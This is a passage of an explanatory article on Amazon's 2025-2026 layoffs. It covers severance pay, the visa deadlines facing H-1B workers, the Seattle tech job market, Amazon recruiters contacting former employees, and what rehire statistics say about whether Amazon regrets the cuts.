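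In Amazon's October 2025 message, Galetti promised that recruiters would put internal candidates first. She did not repeat this promise in the January message, though recruiters may have kept doing so. On the December layoffs, EconoTimes cited GeekWire as reporting only that people who did not move to another internal job "may qualify" for the benefits. If Amazon gave US employees 90 days again, those it told on 1 December will stay on the payroll until about 1 March 2027.

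The January cuts reached at least five countries. Mediaweek mentions emails to staff in the United States, Britain and India. Bloomberg's *Amazon Sends Premature Layoff Email to Workers Fearing Big Cuts* (2026) reports that the AWS email Amazon sent too early referred to affected colleagues in the United States, Canada and Costa Rica.

Mediaweek describes the 90 days of pay without distinguishing between the countries. But Galetti had told all staff that timing would depend on local and national requirements, so Mediaweek may be describing the American terms. British law, for example, requires an employer planning 100 or more redundancies at one establishment to begin consulting employees' representatives at least 45 days before the first dismissal takes effect. Amazon hasn't published separate terms for any of the other four countries.

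Washington's November notice listed the retail layoffs as permanent, KIRO 7 reported, meaning Amazon did not expect to call these employees back when business picked up. They can still apply for new jobs at the company.

### Workers on US visas

Losing a job is riskier for employees whose right to live in the United States depends on it. Many foreign engineers have H-1B status, which requires an employer to sponsor them. Under a federal rule that took effect in 2017, H-1B workers can generally stay for up to 60 days after their employment ends or until their authorised stay expires, whichever comes first. Within that time, they normally need a new employer to file a petition for them. Otherwise, they must apply for another status or leave the country.

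The 90 days on the payroll can make this easier, because US Citizenship and Immigration Services usually counts the 60 days from the last day for which an employer pays wages. Someone who received the January email would have been paid until about 28 April, so they could have stayed until about 27 June, five months after learning of the layoff.

But that person would have stopped working in January, and it is less clear whether being paid without working preserves H-1B status. If the 60 days started with the email, they would have ended around 29 March, a month before Amazon stopped paying, so a cautious worker would have treated March as the deadline.

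The internal search therefore matters more to visa holders than to their colleagues. Amazon already sponsors them, so they can transfer without finding a new sponsor, though Amazon may have to file an amended petition if the job or its location changes substantially. An H-1B worker may accept a worse internal job to keep that sponsorship. Nobody has published how many of the people laid off hold visas.

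### Looking for work inside Amazon and in Seattle

Laid-off employees had to compete with one another for Amazon's vacancies, so the number who could stay depended on how many jobs Amazon still wanted to fill. The 90 days for the October 2025 group ended around 26 January, and two days later Amazon announced cuts that would send up to 16,000 more people looking for jobs. Amazon was hiring, but an opening in machine learning would be of little use to a recruiter or tax specialist.

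The Seattle job market was also crowded. The Seattle Times (2026) reported that technology companies laid off almost 9,800 people in Washington state between January 2025 and early February 2026. Amazon's two large notices covered 4,501 of them, nearly half, if the newspaper counted both in full. Another 393 had worked for the mobile phone company T-Mobile.

Other companies that might have hired these people were also cutting jobs. Ramesh (2026), in *Amazon cuts jobs, then turns to former employees for help*, listed about 8,000 layoffs at Meta earlier in 2026, another 4,800 at Microsoft and about 21,000 at Oracle over the previous year. Ramesh did not say where those jobs were, but Microsoft is based near Seattle and Meta has a large presence there.

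Layoff counts give an incomplete picture of a job market because they leave out hiring and how long people take to find work. The Seattle Times's count also stops in February. Amazon's later notices in Washington covered fewer than 300 people, so it added fewer people to the competition for jobs after January. Even so, a software engineer leaving Amazon that spring would have been competing with hundreds of former colleagues with similar experience.

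Amazon's attendance rules made the layoffs harder for at least one employee. A single parent told Business Insider that they had moved to Seattle in June 2025 because of the return-to-office order, then lost their job in the October round. Briefly's *6 laid-off Amazon workers share how they got the bad news* summarises the article, which included five other accounts. Six people can't represent the 14,000 laid off, but this case shows how someone can end up looking for work in a city they moved to only because of Amazon.

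### The emails to former employees

In September 2026 Business Insider reported that Amazon was contacting former employees, including some it had laid off, about open jobs. Business Insider based its report on recruiters' emails and a statement from Amazon. People who return to a former employer are often called boomerang hires.

Some of the emails came from recruiters for Swami Sivasubramanian's AWS organisation, which works on AI agents. In August they wrote to former Amazon employees who had worked on AI and machine learning. One recruiter called the effort "Swami's Boomerang Reengagement Initiative", according to Business Standard's *Amazon reaches out to former workers for AI, cloud jobs* (2026). In one email, a recruiter wrote that "a lot has changed since you were here" and described the work in AI and machine learning as compelling.

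A recruiter for the AWS finance department wrote to another former employee, who had left on good terms. That person would need only one short round of interviews before the offer stage, 鲍 reported. The recruiter also asked whether the return-to-office order was the main reason they left, so that Amazon could consider their preferences about location and remote work when contacting them in future.

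Amazon spokesperson Haley Silva replied that hiring former employees was a normal, long-standing practice across the company, and denied that it was a new programme for AI or cloud computing. She said people Amazon had laid off could be eligible, but the company was filling current vacancies and was not specifically looking for people who had left because of the office rule. That rule, which has required attendance five days a week since January 2025, had not changed.

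The recruiter's question about remote work seems at odds with that last point. If the rule is firm, Amazon can offer little to someone who left because of it. The recruiter may have asked to avoid sending unsuitable offers, or may have known of exceptions. The question alone is not evidence that Amazon plans to relax the rule.

Silva's statement is consistent with the initiative's name, since a company that has rehired people for years can also have one department that decides to contact its former AI staff all at once. But the name suggests a more organised effort than a recruiter occasionally contacting an old colleague.

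### How common is it to rehire people?

Amazon has not published how many former employees it has rehired, either in total or from the recent layoffs. Data from other companies show that rehiring is common, but that few people return after a layoff.

ADP found that 35% of new US hires in March 2025 were returning to a former employer, up from 31% a year earlier. In the technology sector, the share was close to two-thirds. According to ADP, companies rehire former employees because they already know how the company works, so they become productive sooner, and because they may have skills that are hard to find elsewhere.

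The share of hires who were former employees could have risen from 31% to 35% simply because companies hired fewer newcomers. If a company hires 31 former employees and 69 newcomers one year, then 31 former employees and 58 newcomers the next, the share rises by that amount. ADP's figures also predate Amazon's large layoffs by at least seven months, so they can't show whether companies are now reversing cuts they made because of AI.

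The workforce analytics company Visier found that companies eventually rehire about 5.3% of the people they lay off, according to Ramesh. This is closer to the question about Amazon than ADP's much higher figure, which is the share of new hires who are former employees, including those who resigned. Both figures can be right, because a company could lay off 1,000 people, rehire 53 of them, and fill many of its other vacancies with people who had resigned.

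At Visier's rate, Amazon would eventually rehire about 1,600 of the 30,000 people laid off in its two large rounds. This is only an illustration, since Amazon may differ from the average, but it can be compared with any figure Amazon publishes. Several hundred rehires could be fewer than is typical after layoffs of that size, even though the number would sound like a major reversal.

### Does Amazon regret the layoffs?

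*Amazon kryper till korset* (Stenlund, 2026), an article on the Swedish business site Realtid, suggested that Amazon may have laid some people off too hastily. The headline is an idiom for swallowing one's pride. Ramesh reported that, in a survey by the recruitment firm Robert Half, three in ten US hiring managers who had eliminated jobs after introducing AI later had to hire for the same or similar roles. But the survey was not specific to Amazon, and Robert Half earns money when companies hire.

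The finance email is poor evidence that Amazon regrets the layoffs, because its recipient had probably resigned. A recruiter would be unlikely to ask someone Amazon had dismissed whether the office rule had made them leave. The emails to AI staff are more relevant, because Mediaweek reported that internal Slack messages suggested the January cuts had reached Bedrock, AWS's AI service. If Amazon had paid a Bedrock engineer severance and then asked them to return to much the same job seven months later, that would suggest it had made a mistake, but no such case has become public.

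Even people who return to the same team may not get their old jobs back. DevStyleR described a marketing employee who lost a job at Amazon in January 2023 and rejoined the same social marketing team later that year, but in a newly opened position on a different line of business.

A second possibility is that Amazon now needs different skills. Jassy had predicted that AI would reduce the need for some jobs and increase it for others, which fits with hiring machine learning specialists while cutting human resources staff. But this explains the emails less well, because the recipients had already worked on AI at Amazon, and the company would have had less need to invite former AI specialists back if it had kept them all.

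The cuts in the AGI group make the timing of this recruiting odd. Recruiters for the agents organisation were writing to former AI staff in August. If Amazon gave the AGI employees the usual 90 days, they were on the payroll until about 20 October and were looking for new jobs inside the company at the same time. They may have lacked the skills the agents organisation needed, since some worked on data services. The two organisations may also have failed to coordinate, or the recruiters may have contacted both groups.

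Ordinary recruiting explains more of the evidence. After the earlier layoffs, in 2023, Ian Wilson, then a vice president of human resources at AWS, told employees that many of those affected were still eligible for rehire and that Amazon should consider how to approach people who wanted to return, according to 鲍. In April 2023, The Spokesman-Review reported that a recruiter had asked a former Amazon worker about coming back on a contract. A recruiting executive told the newspaper that technology companies often seek former workers for contract work because they can start quickly.

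These examples support Silva's claim that the practice is old. They also predate the AI agents that Amazon's engineers now use, so they can't have been a response to AI failing to replace people. Other tech companies also rehire former employees. Salesforce, a business software company, encouraged former workers to return in 2023, months after cutting about 8,000 jobs. Ramesh, citing CNBC, reported that about 20% of the software engineers Google hired for AI work in 2025 had worked there before.

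Amazon has a good reason to contact them now because it is competing with Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic for AI specialists. A former employee is easier to assess than a stranger because Amazon has already seen their work, and a shorter interview process may let it make an offer before a competitor does. Thousands of other technology workers can be struggling to find jobs at the same time, because a surplus of general software developers does little to relieve a shortage of people who can build AI agents.

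Amazon's offer will have come too late for some of the people it laid off. An H-1B worker who lost a job in January and found no new sponsor would have had to leave the country or change status by late June at the latest, more than a month before the August emails. Rehiring that person could require a new visa petition as well as an interview.
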